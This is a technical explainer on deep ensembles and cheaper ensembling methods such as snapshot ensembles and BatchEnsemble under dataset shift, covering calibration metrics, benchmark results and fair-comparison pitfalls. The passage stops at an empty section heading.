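# BatchEnsemble, MIMO, snapshot and packed ensembles compared with deep ensembles on shifted data

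## Deep ensembles, dataset shift and the costs that cheap ensembles cut

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks that share one architecture and one training set but train independently, each from its own random starting weights. The ensemble averages the networks' predicted probabilities. Practitioners use deep ensembles because they are usually somewhat more accurate than a single network, and because their predicted probabilities are closer to the real chance of being right. Both benefits matter most when the data in use differ from the training data, as when a hospital replaces its scanner or a wildlife camera moves to another forest. The drawback is that five networks need about five times the computing and storage of one.

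A cheap ensemble averages several predictions but needs less training computation, storage or inference computation than a deep ensemble. Some methods save several copies of one network during a single training run. In others, the predictors share most of their weights or divide one network between them. Each predictor in the average is called a member, whether or not it has its own weights. The baseline for every comparison is the single model, which is one network of the same architecture trained in the usual way.

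### Averaging and why it helps

Take a classifier that assigns a probability to each possible class $y$ of an input $x$. For $M$ members with weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$, the deep ensemble predicts

$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,\theta_m).$$

The ensemble's answer is the class with the highest averaged probability, and that probability is its confidence. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, turned this old idea into a standard recipe for estimating uncertainty, with five members as the default. Random starting weights and a random order of training examples made the members varied enough. They also tried bagging, the classical method of training each member on a random resample of the data, but it made results worse because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct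 training examples, and neural networks perform worse with fewer distinct examples.

The benefit of averaging has an exact form when the loss is the squared error. For predictions $q_1,\dots,q_M$ with average $\bar q$ and a true value $y$, a 1994 theorem of Krogh and Vedelsby, which Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extend to other losses, states that

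$$(\bar q-y)^2=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(q_m-y)^2-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(q_m-\bar q)^2.$$

The ensemble's loss, on the left side, equals the members' average loss minus the spread of their predictions around the ensemble's prediction.

Suppose the right answer is 1, one member predicts 0.9 and the other 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The ensemble predicts 0.7, so its squared error is 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the spread, which is the square of each member's 0.2 distance from the average prediction. Two members at 0.71 and 0.69 would also average 0.7, but their mean squared error is 0.0901, so averaging reduces the error by only 0.0001. Averaging near-copies of one network therefore gains almost nothing, however many there are.

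A similar decomposition holds for any convex loss, including the cross-entropy that most classifiers minimise in training. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, note that Jensen's inequality prevents the subtracted term from being negative, but that for cross-entropy the term also depends on the true label. If the two members above assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the true class, their cross-entropies are 0.105 and 0.693, which average 0.399. The ensemble's averaged probability is 0.7, which gives a lower cross-entropy of 0.357.

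This guarantee only compares the ensemble with its average member, so a single member can still do better alone, as the one that predicted 0.9 does. It also doesn't hold for accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. With two classes, suppose one member gives the true class a probability of 0.55 and the other gives it 0.10. The first is right and the second is wrong, so their average accuracy is one half. The ensemble's averaged probability is 0.325, which makes its prediction wrong, so it does worse than its average member on that input.

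More variety among an ensemble's members is not always better. Wood and colleagues compared ensembles of small networks with 20 hidden units each to ensembles of larger networks with 100, using the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. The small networks differed more from one another, but the larger ones were so much better individually that their ensemble had the lower loss.

### Dataset shift and the test sets

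Dataset shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a model is used on. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly (2026), in *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift*, define covariate shift as the special case in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, a blurred photograph of a dog still has the label "dog", but such photographs are rare in a training set of sharp pictures.

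Most experiments on efficient ensembles use artificial dataset shift. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which corrupts the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It applies 15 kinds of corruption from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression), each at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. The benchmark is meant for networks that have not trained on these corruptions. The paper also introduced CIFAR-10-C, which does the same to the small images of the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. CIFAR-100-C is its counterpart with 100 classes.

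*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which tests a different kind of shift with 30,000 artistic renditions, including cartoons, of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets, is the usual reference for naturally occurring shifts. In some of the datasets, the test data come from sources absent from training, such as tissue slides from a new hospital or photographs from new camera traps. In others, the sources are the same but their proportions change, and the main score is often the one for the group on which the model does worst. Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to synthetic corruption need not carry over to real shifts, so a ranking of methods on CIFAR-10-C is only indirect evidence of how they would compare on data from a new hospital.

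The corrupted benchmarks are also out of date for models trained on web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web image collections already contain blur and compression artefacts, so most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer a shift for models trained on those collections. A high score from such a model may only reflect earlier training on similar damage. The corruptions are still a shift for a network trained from scratch on clean CIFAR-10 or ImageNet images.

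### Measuring accuracy and confidence

Accuracy is the fraction of $n$ test inputs whose predicted class $\hat y_i$ equals the true class $y_i$:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1(\hat y_i=y_i).$$

It ignores confidence altogether. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes confidence into account by averaging minus the log of the probability given to the true class:

$$\text{NLL}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i).$$

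A lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) is better. A probability of 0.5 for the true class adds 0.69 to the total and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the total. The expected NLL is lowest only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) asks whether confidence matches accuracy. Among 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. To compute it, one sorts the predictions by confidence into $S$ bins $B_1,\dots,B_S$, often 15, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

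$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|B_s|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_s)-\text{conf}(B_s)\bigr|.$$

Lower is again better, but ECE can mislead on its own, so it is safest to read it alongside NLL. A classifier that ignores its input and always returns the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated but useless. ECE also depends on the choice of bins and becomes unreliable on small test sets. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) stress this limitation in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*.

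Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and there is a remedy that costs almost nothing. Temperature scaling divides the logits $z(x)$, the raw scores a network computes before converting them to probabilities, by a single number $T$:

$$p(y\mid x;T)=\text{softmax}\bigl(z(x)/T\bigr)_y.$$

One chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data. Values above 1 make the probabilities less extreme. The order of the classes stays the same, so a single model's accuracy does not change. With an ensemble, one must also decide whether to scale before or after averaging. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports that this method reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network on the 100-class CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. Such a large improvement from one fitted number makes training five networks just for calibration look excessive when the held-out and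 test data come from the same distribution, as Guo and colleagues assumed.

### The benchmark that made deep ensembles the standard

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, dropped that assumption. They compared a single model, the same model with temperature scaling fitted on clean validation data, a deep ensemble of ten members, and several approximate Bayesian methods, which treat the weights as uncertain. The tasks covered images, newsgroup posts and advertisement clicks. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they trained residual networks, a common image architecture, with 20 and 50 layers respectively, and tested them on 16 kinds of corruption at five severities.

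| Results over all corrupted test sets (Ovadia and colleagues) | Single model | Temperature scaling | Deep ensemble, 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median NLL | 1.120 | 0.871 | 0.653 |
| CIFAR-10, median ECE | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper-quartile ECE | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median NLL | 2.912 | 2.837 | 2.446 |
| ImageNet, median ECE | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
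| ImageNet, upper-quartile ECE | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |

The deep ensemble performs best in every row. At the median CIFAR-10 corruption, temperature scaling achieves 87% of the ensemble's improvement in ECE. At the upper quartile, where the calibration error is larger, it achieves 61%. On ImageNet, the figures are 43% at the median and 32% at the upper quartile. On the advertising data, where the experimenters simulated shift by replacing category labels with random ones, scaling made the probabilities slightly worse. A temperature fitted on clean data corrects the overconfidence found there, but overconfidence grows as the data shift further from it.

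Ovadia and colleagues also varied the number of ensemble members. Going up to 50 still helped, but about five gave most of the gain. They tested this under increasing Gaussian blur, so five is a rule of thumb for moderate image damage. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly have since proved that more severe covariate shift can require a larger ensemble, but their theorems cover a class of models that average over random partitions of the input space, not neural networks.

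Ovadia and colleagues tested whether the ensemble did better simply because ten networks have more weights than one. They doubled the number of filters in the single CIFAR-10 network, and under medium to strong shift the wider network was neither more accurate nor better calibrated. This is good evidence against the simplest form of that explanation, but the number of weights was not matched. Doubling the filters multiplies a convolutional network's weights by roughly four, while the ensemble had ten times as many as the single network. They also ran the control only on CIFAR-10.

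Other methods did better than the deep ensemble in some tests. On MNIST, stochastic variational inference, a Bayesian method, did best under strong shift. On the most heavily altered advertising data, the ensemble did worse than dropout, which averages predictions made with random parts of one network switched off. Every method's probabilities got worse as the shift grew.

Recent work mostly supports the 2019 result. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, repeated the CIFAR-10 protocol with four 18-layer networks. At the highest corruption severity, the deep ensemble raised accuracy only from 55.8% to 57.5%, but cut NLL from 2.545 to 1.682 and ECE from 0.323 to 0.206. Under heavy corruption, the ensemble therefore mainly improves the predicted probabilities, though its calibration remains poor.

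Roschewitz and colleagues studied natural shifts in eight image tasks, from mammography to wildlife photographs, partly because earlier studies disagreed on whether ensembles are better calibrated than their members. Under shift, ensembles of three models were better calibrated than individual models with every calibration method the team applied. But they drew the three models at random from a pool of mixed architectures, so these were not strictly deep ensembles.

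Temperatures fitted on clean data have also failed to improve calibration on shifted data in a more recent test. On satellite images with simulated cloud, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. Ensembles reduced the error, but it remained large.

### Four costs, and which methods cut them

An ensemble's overhead has at least four parts: training compute, stored parameters, inference compute for each prediction, and latency, which is the time a user waits for that prediction. A deep ensemble with $M$ members needs about $M$ times as much of the first three as a single network. Latency may rise much less if there is enough hardware to run the members in parallel, but running them one after another on a single device takes $M$ times as long.

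"Cheap" can refer to any of these, and two of the best-known methods reduce only one or two of them. A snapshot ensemble keeps copies of one network from different moments of a single training run. Training takes about as much compute as it does for one model, but every copy still has to be stored and run.

BatchEnsemble gives its members one shared set of weights, which each member rescales with small vectors of its own. Zamyatin and colleagues measured the effect with four members:

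| | Single model | Deep ensemble | BatchEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 11.17 million | 44.71 million | 11.22 million |
| Training time | 15 min | 1 h 15 min | 1 h 1 min |

BatchEnsemble needs little more storage than a single model, but training it takes only a fifth less time than training the deep ensemble, because Zamyatin and colleagues passed every training example through all four members. Splitting each batch among the members saves compute but leaves each member with a quarter of the examples per step. At prediction time, averaging four members always requires four forward passes' worth of arithmetic. BatchEnsemble combines these passes into one batched operation, which shortens the wait if the processor has spare capacity.

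The next table compares families of efficient ensembles with a deep ensemble with the same number of members. The entries are based on how each method is built, and actual timings will vary with hardware and implementation.

| Family | Training compute | Stored parameters | Inference compute | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-run (snapshots) | Cut to about one run | Not cut | Not cut | Not cut |
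| Shared-weight (BatchEnsemble) | Cut little, or not at all, if every member trains on every example | Cut to just over one network | Not cut | Cut if the device can run the members in parallel |
| Multi-head (shared early layers, separate outputs) | Cut for the shared layers | Cut for the shared layers | Cut for the shared layers | Cut, more so the more layers are shared |
| Multi-input (one network takes several inputs at once) | Cut to about one network per step; extra steps reduce the saving | Cut to just over one network | Cut to about one pass | Cut to about one pass |
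| Divided (one network split into smaller ones) | Cut, depending on the size of the parts | Cut, depending on the size of the parts | Cut, depending on the size of the parts | Cut if the hardware handles many small layers well |

The last three families can reduce all four resource requirements, but the decomposition of the loss indicates two ways this may increase the ensemble's loss. When members share early layers, they use the same features, so their errors tend to be alike and the subtracted term small. Members that divide one network's capacity can differ more, but each has less capacity, so their average loss may rise.

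## Measuring how much of the benefit a cheap ensemble keeps

Sharing features or splitting capacity can cost an ensemble part of its benefit, and theory does not give the size of the loss. Measuring it takes three models with the same architecture, training data and test set: a single model, a deep ensemble and the cheap ensemble. The share of gain kept is the cheap ensemble's improvement over the single model, divided by the deep ensemble's improvement on the same metric:

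$$\text{share of gain kept}=\frac{L_{\text{single}}-L_{\text{cheap}}}{L_{\text{single}}-L_{\text{deep}}}.$$

Here $L$ is any metric where lower is better, such as NLL, ECE or error rate. For accuracy, both differences change sign, so the ratio stays the same.

### Reading the share

In a hypothetical example, a single model has an NLL of 1.00 on a corrupted test set, a deep ensemble 0.80 and a cheap ensemble 0.90. The cheap ensemble lowers NLL by 0.10, compared with 0.20 for the deep ensemble, so it keeps 50% of the benefit. If its NLL were 1.05, the share would be −25%, and at 0.75 it would be 125%.

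A negative share means the cheap ensemble does worse than one ordinary network, for instance because its members are too weak. A share above 100% means the cheap ensemble beats the deep ensemble, which can happen when the method also regularises training or when the deep ensemble is poorly tuned. In the accuracies that Zamyatin and colleagues report at the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, BatchEnsemble falls below the single model and dropout is slightly above the deep ensemble.

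The share of the deep ensemble's gain that a cheap ensemble keeps is unstable when that gain is small, because any error in measuring the cheap ensemble's gain is divided by it. In an invented example, the single model's error rate is 6.0%, the deep ensemble's is 5.0% and the cheap ensemble's is 5.5%. If a different random seed changed the cheap ensemble's error rate by 0.3 points, its share would move from 50% to 20% or 80%. If the deep ensemble gained 10 points and the cheap ensemble gained 5, the same change would move the share only to 47% or 53%.

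In the test by Zamyatin and colleagues, the deep ensemble gained 1.7 points of accuracy, but the 95% interval for BatchEnsemble's accuracy was ±1.5 points, so an estimate of the share of that gain BatchEnsemble kept would be mostly noise. A share of the NLL gain is much more reliable, because that gain was 0.86 and none of the NLL intervals exceeds ±0.17. It is best to print the raw scores next to any share, and to omit the share when the deep ensemble's gain is within the noise.

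A weak baseline also distorts the result. If the single model in the first example were undertrained and had an NLL of 1.20, and the two ensembles stayed the same, the cheap ensemble's share of the benefit would rise from 50% to 75%.

### Why raw NLL and ECE can mislead

Raw NLL depends both on how well a model tells the classes apart and on how confident it is overall, which temperature scaling can correct. One method may therefore look better than another only because its default confidence happens to suit the test set. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue that comparing methods without first scaling each one can produce an arbitrary ranking.

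On CIFAR-10, dropout and two approximate Bayesian methods had better raw likelihoods than an ordinary network, but temperature scaling removed most of that advantage on three of the four architectures. On ImageNet, test-time augmentation, which gives each member a different random crop of the image, improved a deep ensemble's accuracy but worsened its raw likelihood because it miscalibrated the ensemble's confidence. After temperature scaling, an ensemble of 50 networks had an NLL of 0.739 with augmentation and 0.788 without it.

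Ashukha and colleagues therefore use the calibrated log-likelihood, which is the log-likelihood at the best temperature. CIFAR has no separate validation set, and networks trained with some images held out would not be comparable with those trained on the full training set. So they split the test set randomly in half, fit the temperature on each half and compute the log-likelihood on the other. They repeat this five times and average the results. The calibrated log-likelihood has a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy, so it is far from a pure measure of uncertainty.

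For shifted data, that procedure has to change to fit the temperature on clean held-out data, because users rarely have labelled examples of the shift in advance. Fitting it on half of a corrupted test set still helps with diagnosis, since it separates general overconfidence from other faults, but the resulting score is better than a user could obtain. A comparison should state which data it used to fit the temperature, and whether it scales before or after averaging.

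ECE is still an unreliable way to rank methods after temperature scaling. Ashukha and colleagues note that the estimate is biased and that the bias may differ between models, so a small difference between two methods may come from the estimator. They also tested a version with adaptive bins and a threshold on small probabilities, but its ranking of methods changed with the number of bins and the threshold. The Brier score, which Roschewitz and colleagues report alongside ECE, does not use bins. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere.

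*Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* (Gopal, 2021) raises a more radical objection. It treats an ensemble as a set of hypotheses, one of which generated all the data. In its example, outcomes follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and the model represents its uncertainty about that mean with a normal distribution centered on 0. The averaged prediction puts half of all outcomes below 0. If the true mean is 0.5, only about 31% fall there, so the calibration error stays above zero even with unlimited data, although the true mean was quite likely under the model's distribution.

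The example is correct, but it concerns whether the ensemble represents its own uncertainty properly. A user who acts on the averaged probability would still be wrong about how often outcomes fall below 0, and calibration error measures that. ECE is therefore worth reporting to describe the confidence users will see, while methods should be ranked by NLL.

### The deep ensemble equivalent score

The share of gain kept has a further weakness, which is that the first few networks in a deep ensemble bring most of its gain. A method can keep a large share and still be worth only two or three networks. Ashukha and colleagues introduced the deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) score to measure this directly. It is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that does as well as the method under test. For a method $m$ with $k$ members,

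$$\text{DEE}_m(k)=\min\{\,l\ge 1:\ \text{CLL}_{\text{deep}}(l)\ \ge\ \text{CLL}_m(k)\,\},$$

where CLL is the mean calibrated log-likelihood. Linear interpolation between whole numbers of networks allows scores such as 2.6, and the standard deviation across deep ensembles gives upper and lower bounds.

Computing the score requires measuring the deep ensemble's performance at many ensemble sizes. Ashukha and colleagues trained 128 networks for each of four architectures on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 1,024 in total. They trained another 50 on ImageNet. The CIFAR architectures were VGG16, two residual networks with 110 and 164 layers, and a wide residual network. They took most of the settings for the competing methods from the original papers.

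Besides snapshot ensembles and dropout, the comparison included three methods that collect weights from a training run:

- Cyclical SGLD (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics) resembles a snapshot ensemble but adds noise to the gradients and saves three copies per learning-rate cycle.
- Fast geometric ensembling first trains a network and then saves a copy after each of many short cycles, two to four epochs long on CIFAR.
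- SWAG fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights that training visits late in the run, and draws members from it.

The table gives DEE scores, with ranges over the architectures and the two CIFAR datasets. Dropout ran on only two of the architectures.

| Method (Ashukha and colleagues) | CIFAR, 10 members | CIFAR, 100 members | ImageNet, 10 members | ImageNet, 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
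| Snapshot ensemble | 1.9–5.4 | 6.2–100 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 1.6–3.3 | 4.1–28.2 | – | – |
| Fast geometric | 1.7–4.4 | 2.9–9.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| SWAG | 1.5–4.2 | 2.0–6.0 | – | – |
| Dropout | 1.0–1.4 | 1.1–1.5 | – | – |

All these scores are in-domain, meaning the test images come from the same distribution as the training images. They do not measure how many independent networks it would take to match a snapshot ensemble on blurred or noisy photographs.

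Within that limit, the results are unfavourable to low-compute methods when inference uses most of the compute. Averaging ten dropout predictions matched a deep ensemble of at most 1.4 networks, and averaging a hundred was hardly better. Fast geometric ensembles and SWAG also levelled off early. Ashukha and colleagues suggest that such methods stay in one basin, a region of weight space where the loss remains low along straight lines between solutions. Snapshot ensembles and cyclical SGLD kept improving on CIFAR as they added members.

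Each snapshot took 40 epochs to train on CIFAR, so ten took 400, while one ordinary network took 300 or 400 depending on the architecture. With at most a third more training than a single network, ten snapshots matched a deep ensemble of two to five networks. On average, the methods that collect weights reached a given quality on CIFAR with between a half and a fifth as many epochs as deep ensembles, but needed up to 25 times as much inference. The hundred snapshots in the table took 4,000 epochs, at least ten times as many as one ordinary network.

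DEE and the share of gain can differ widely. On ImageNet, ten snapshots kept about 71% of the calibrated NLL gain of ten independent networks, but their DEE was 3.2. The share is more useful for judging how much quality a user would give up, and DEE for judging whether a few independent networks would do as well.

A weakness of DEE is that high scores depend on tiny differences in calibrated NLL, because the deep ensemble's curve flattens as the ensemble grows. On ImageNet, going from one network to five lowered calibrated NLL by 0.112, but going from ten to fifty lowered it by only 0.017. The score also depends on how well the reference networks are trained. With the wide network on CIFAR-10, about 70 snapshots reached a DEE of 100, and Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the independent networks were underfitted. Snapshots probably levelled off early on ImageNet because of a poor learning-rate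 schedule.

DEE can also be measured on shifted data. *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (2020) makes a similar comparison by plotting the log-likelihood of deep ensembles with up to 55 members on rotated MNIST and corrupted CIFAR-10, with a horizontal line for the Bayesian method at each level of shift. The curve crosses the line at the equivalent number of networks. The ensembles' log-likelihood levelled off at around 15 members, so no ensemble size matches a method whose line is above that plateau.

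### Checking whether the members differ

An ensemble may keep only a small share of the benefit because its members are weak or because they are nearly identical. Comparing the members' average NLL with that of the single model shows whether they are weak. Three other measures show how much the members differ, and these also work on unlabelled data collected in deployment.

Disagreement is the fraction of inputs on which two members predict different classes:

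$$d(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\bigl(\hat y_i(\theta_1)\neq\hat y_i(\theta_2)\bigr).$$

For an ensemble with more than two members, disagreement is averaged over all pairs. It tends to rise as accuracy falls, because there are many ways to be wrong. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, derive the disagreement of two classifiers whose predictions are independent apart from their accuracy. For ten classes, their formula gives 19% when both are 90% accurate and 72% when both are 50% accurate. A jump in disagreement on corrupted images therefore doesn't by itself show that an ensemble has become more useful. Fort and colleagues correct for this by dividing disagreement by the error rate, which requires labels. Comparing a cheap ensemble with a deep ensemble on the same images is another safeguard.

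Cosine similarity compares the members' weights, written as long vectors:

$$\cos(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\frac{\theta_1\cdot\theta_2}{\|\theta_1\|\,\|\theta_2\|}.$$

Fort and colleagues found that the weights of networks from different random starts have a cosine similarity near 0, while copies from one training run are much more alike. For methods with shared weights, this comparison requires computing each member's full weights first. Zamyatin and colleagues did this for BatchEnsemble and found a similarity near 1. However, low similarity is weak evidence that members predict differently, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weight vector but not its predictions. Fort and colleagues also sampled weights around a trained network and found that even weights far from it could give very similar predictions.

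The third measure compares the entropy of the averaged prediction with the average entropy of the members:

$$D(x)=H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y).$$

Entropy is high when a prediction spreads its probability over many classes. Suppose one member gives two classes probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and the other gives (0.5, 0.5). Their entropies are 0.325 and 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which average 0.509. The averaged prediction is (0.7, 0.3), with an entropy of 0.611. The difference is 0.611 − 0.509 = 0.102 nats. It would be 0 if the members were identical and 0.693 if each were certain of a different class.

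This measure detects differences that disagreement misses. Members predicting (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) choose the same class, so their disagreement is 0, but the entropy difference is 0.063 nats. Fredsgaard and Schmidt use the entropy difference to measure diversity, and Zamyatin and colleagues report it as Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Fort and colleagues found on CIFAR-10-C that independent networks differed from each other more than members sampled around one trained network did, and that the gap was larger under shift. In-domain DEE scores may therefore not carry over to corrupted images, and methods that stay close to one solution may lose the most.

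Even so, no measure of diversity can replace NLL on the shifted data. If members barely differ, averaging them cannot help much, but a large difference does not show that averaging helps. Fredsgaard and Schmidt point to evidence that members trained jointly can become more different without generalising any better. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that diversity, by any metric, did not meaningfully contribute to a deep ensemble's uncertainty estimates on data from outside the training distribution, and that a larger single model could reproduce the improvements.

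### Unfair comparisons to watch for

Many published gains combine the effect of averaging with that of extra training or capacity. Zamyatin and colleagues got much weaker results from BatchEnsemble than its inventors did, and they attribute most of the difference to scale. The original experiments used wider, deeper networks and trained them for 250 to 375 epochs, compared with 75 in the newer study. The original single models also performed better than those in earlier benchmarks, which suggests that part of the reported quality came from capacity rather than ensembling. Researchers can separate these effects by giving the single model the same width and training schedule as the efficient ensemble, and by adding a larger single model as a separate baseline.

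Models trained for the same number of epochs can receive different amounts of training. A four-member BatchEnsemble that passes every example through all its members processes each example four times per epoch, while one that splits each batch among its members processes it once. In the first case, the shared weights receive gradients from all four passes. Papers should state which variant they use and report total training compute.

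Averaging one network's predictions over augmented inputs can also match averaging over several networks. In the ImageNet experiments of Ashukha and colleagues, one network averaged over 50 random crops had a calibrated NLL of 0.805, the same as ten independent networks that each saw one central crop. An efficient ensemble that needs many forward passes should therefore be compared with a single model using the same number of augmented passes.

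Tuning can bias the comparison in either direction. Ovadia and colleagues tuned every method separately, except on ImageNet. Most studies choose settings for a single model and reuse them for the deep ensemble, and Fredsgaard and Schmidt showed that this can worsen the ensemble's results. In three of their four tasks, the best weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was lower for an ensemble than for one network. Tuning weight decay for the ensemble cut the error from 19.22% to 18.47% when classifying molecular graphs but changed nothing on another task. The improvements are modest, but an undertuned deep ensemble gains less over a single model, which makes the share of that gain kept by each efficient ensemble look larger.

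One random seed is not enough to measure differences this small. Ashukha and colleagues trained enough networks to average over many deep ensembles, but they give no spread for their snapshot ensemble on ImageNet, so its scores of 3.2 and 4.2 deserve less confidence than the CIFAR figures. Zamyatin and colleagues used five seeds with 95% intervals, which is a reasonable minimum for a comparison on CIFAR.

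An average over all severities can hide how a method performs in the conditions the ensemble was meant to handle. Ovadia and colleagues found that most methods had similar ECE under mild corruption and differed only as it grew stronger. They plotted each severity separately, with quartiles and extremes across corruption types. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026), which tests four-member ensembles with a shared backbone, also plots ECE at each of the five severities.

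Averaging the shares themselves is even worse. Suppose a cheap ensemble keeps 90% of a deep ensemble's NLL gain of 0.02 at severity 1, and 30% of its gain of 0.60 at severity 5. The shares average 60%, but the cheap ensemble has kept only 0.198 of the total gain of 0.62, or 32%.

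## Taking several members from one training run

Training a deep ensemble takes a lot of compute, in large part because every member starts from random weights. But a network passes through many sets of weights during one run, and some of them already classify well. Saving several of these avoids the repeated training, but averaging their predictions helps only if the saved networks differ enough.

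### Snapshot ensembles

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Ordinary training keeps it high for much of the run and then cuts it, and the error drops sharply only after the cut. Copies saved before the cut are therefore inaccurate, while those saved afterward are nearly alike. In *Snapshot Ensembles*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2017) instead lowered the learning rate several times in one run. Each time the rate nears zero, the network settles at a low loss and they save a copy, called a snapshot. They then start the next cycle by abruptly raising the rate, which pushes the weights away from that solution.

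Within each cycle the learning rate follows half a cosine wave:

$$\alpha(t)=\frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left(\cos\left(\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{mod}(t-1,\lceil T/M\rceil)}{\lceil T/M\rceil}\right)+1\right).$$

Here $t$ counts weight updates, $T$ is the total number of updates, $M$ is the number of cycles and $\alpha_0$ is the learning rate at each restart.

In a run of 300 epochs (passes through the training data) with six cycles and $\alpha_0=0.2$, each cycle lasts 50 epochs. With 50,000 training images in batches of 64, an epoch has 782 updates, so a cycle has 39,100. The learning rate falls from 0.2 to 0.171 after 12.5 epochs, 0.1 after 25, 0.029 after 37.5 and 0.005 after 45. It is almost zero at epoch 50, when the first snapshot is saved. The rate returns to 0.2 at update 39,101, and the other snapshots follow at epochs 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300.

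The ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of the last $m$ snapshots, which have trained longest and tend to be the most accurate:

$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}p(y\mid x,\theta_{M-i}).$$

With $m=3$, the example uses the snapshots from epochs 200, 250 and 300. A user can save all six snapshots and choose $m$ later, based on how much computation is available for each prediction.

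Huang and colleagues compared this method with two controls that had the same training budget. One took copies of the network at equal intervals from a run with an ordinary learning-rate schedule. The other kept the cosine cycles but gave the network new random weights at the start of each, which makes it a deep ensemble of briefly trained networks. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100, with $\alpha_0=0.2$ for the snapshots. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.

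| Error, % (Huang and colleagues) | Single model | Copies without cycles | New weights each cycle | Snapshot ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 110 layers | 5.52 / 28.02 | 5.49 / 26.97 | 6.66 / 24.54 | 5.32 / 24.19 |
| Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 5.43 / 23.55 | 5.18 / 22.81 | 5.95 / 21.38 | 4.73 / 21.56 |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | 5.24 / 24.42 | 5.20 / 24.63 | 5.43 / 22.51 | 4.84 / 21.93 |
| DenseNet, 100 layers | 3.74 / 19.25 | 3.80 / 19.30 | 4.52 / 18.38 | 3.44 / 17.41 |

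Snapshots lowered the error by 1.8 to 3.8 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.2 to 0.7 points on CIFAR-10. Copies from an ordinary schedule lowered it little and sometimes raised it, but that control is weak because it includes copies from the early, inaccurate part of the run. The DenseNet baselines come from the paper that introduced the architecture, not from new runs.

Ensembles whose members each started from new random weights achieved most of the snapshots' improvement on CIFAR-100, and with the wide network they improved slightly more than the snapshots did. On CIFAR-10, they did worse than a single model for every architecture. Training from scratch for only 40 or 50 epochs made each member less accurate, and on CIFAR-10, the easier dataset, the extra variety among members did not make up for this. With a larger training budget, these ensembles approach a true deep ensemble, and Huang and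 colleagues found that they eventually overtake the snapshots.

The learning rate has to be high enough at each restart. With $\alpha_0=0.1$, the 110-layer ResNet's snapshot ensemble had an error of 5.73% on CIFAR-10, worse than the single model. In most cases $\alpha_0=0.2$ did better, presumably because a larger jump leads to more varied solutions.

The number of cycles mattered less on CIFAR-100. With the 40-layer DenseNet and 300 epochs, the error was 22.92% for two cycles, 21.93% for six and 22.16% for ten. On ImageNet, a 50-layer ResNet trained for 90 epochs had an error of 24.01% as a single model, 23.33% as two snapshots and 23.96% as three, so the third snapshot removed most of the gain. Huang and colleagues suspect that 30 epochs per cycle are too few for the network to converge on such a large dataset. The training budget therefore limits how many snapshots are useful.

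"Snapshot Ensembles" also compares the 40-layer DenseNet's snapshots with fully trained independent networks on CIFAR-100. The snapshot ensemble did about as well as an ensemble of two such networks, using the training compute of one.

### Fast geometric ensembling

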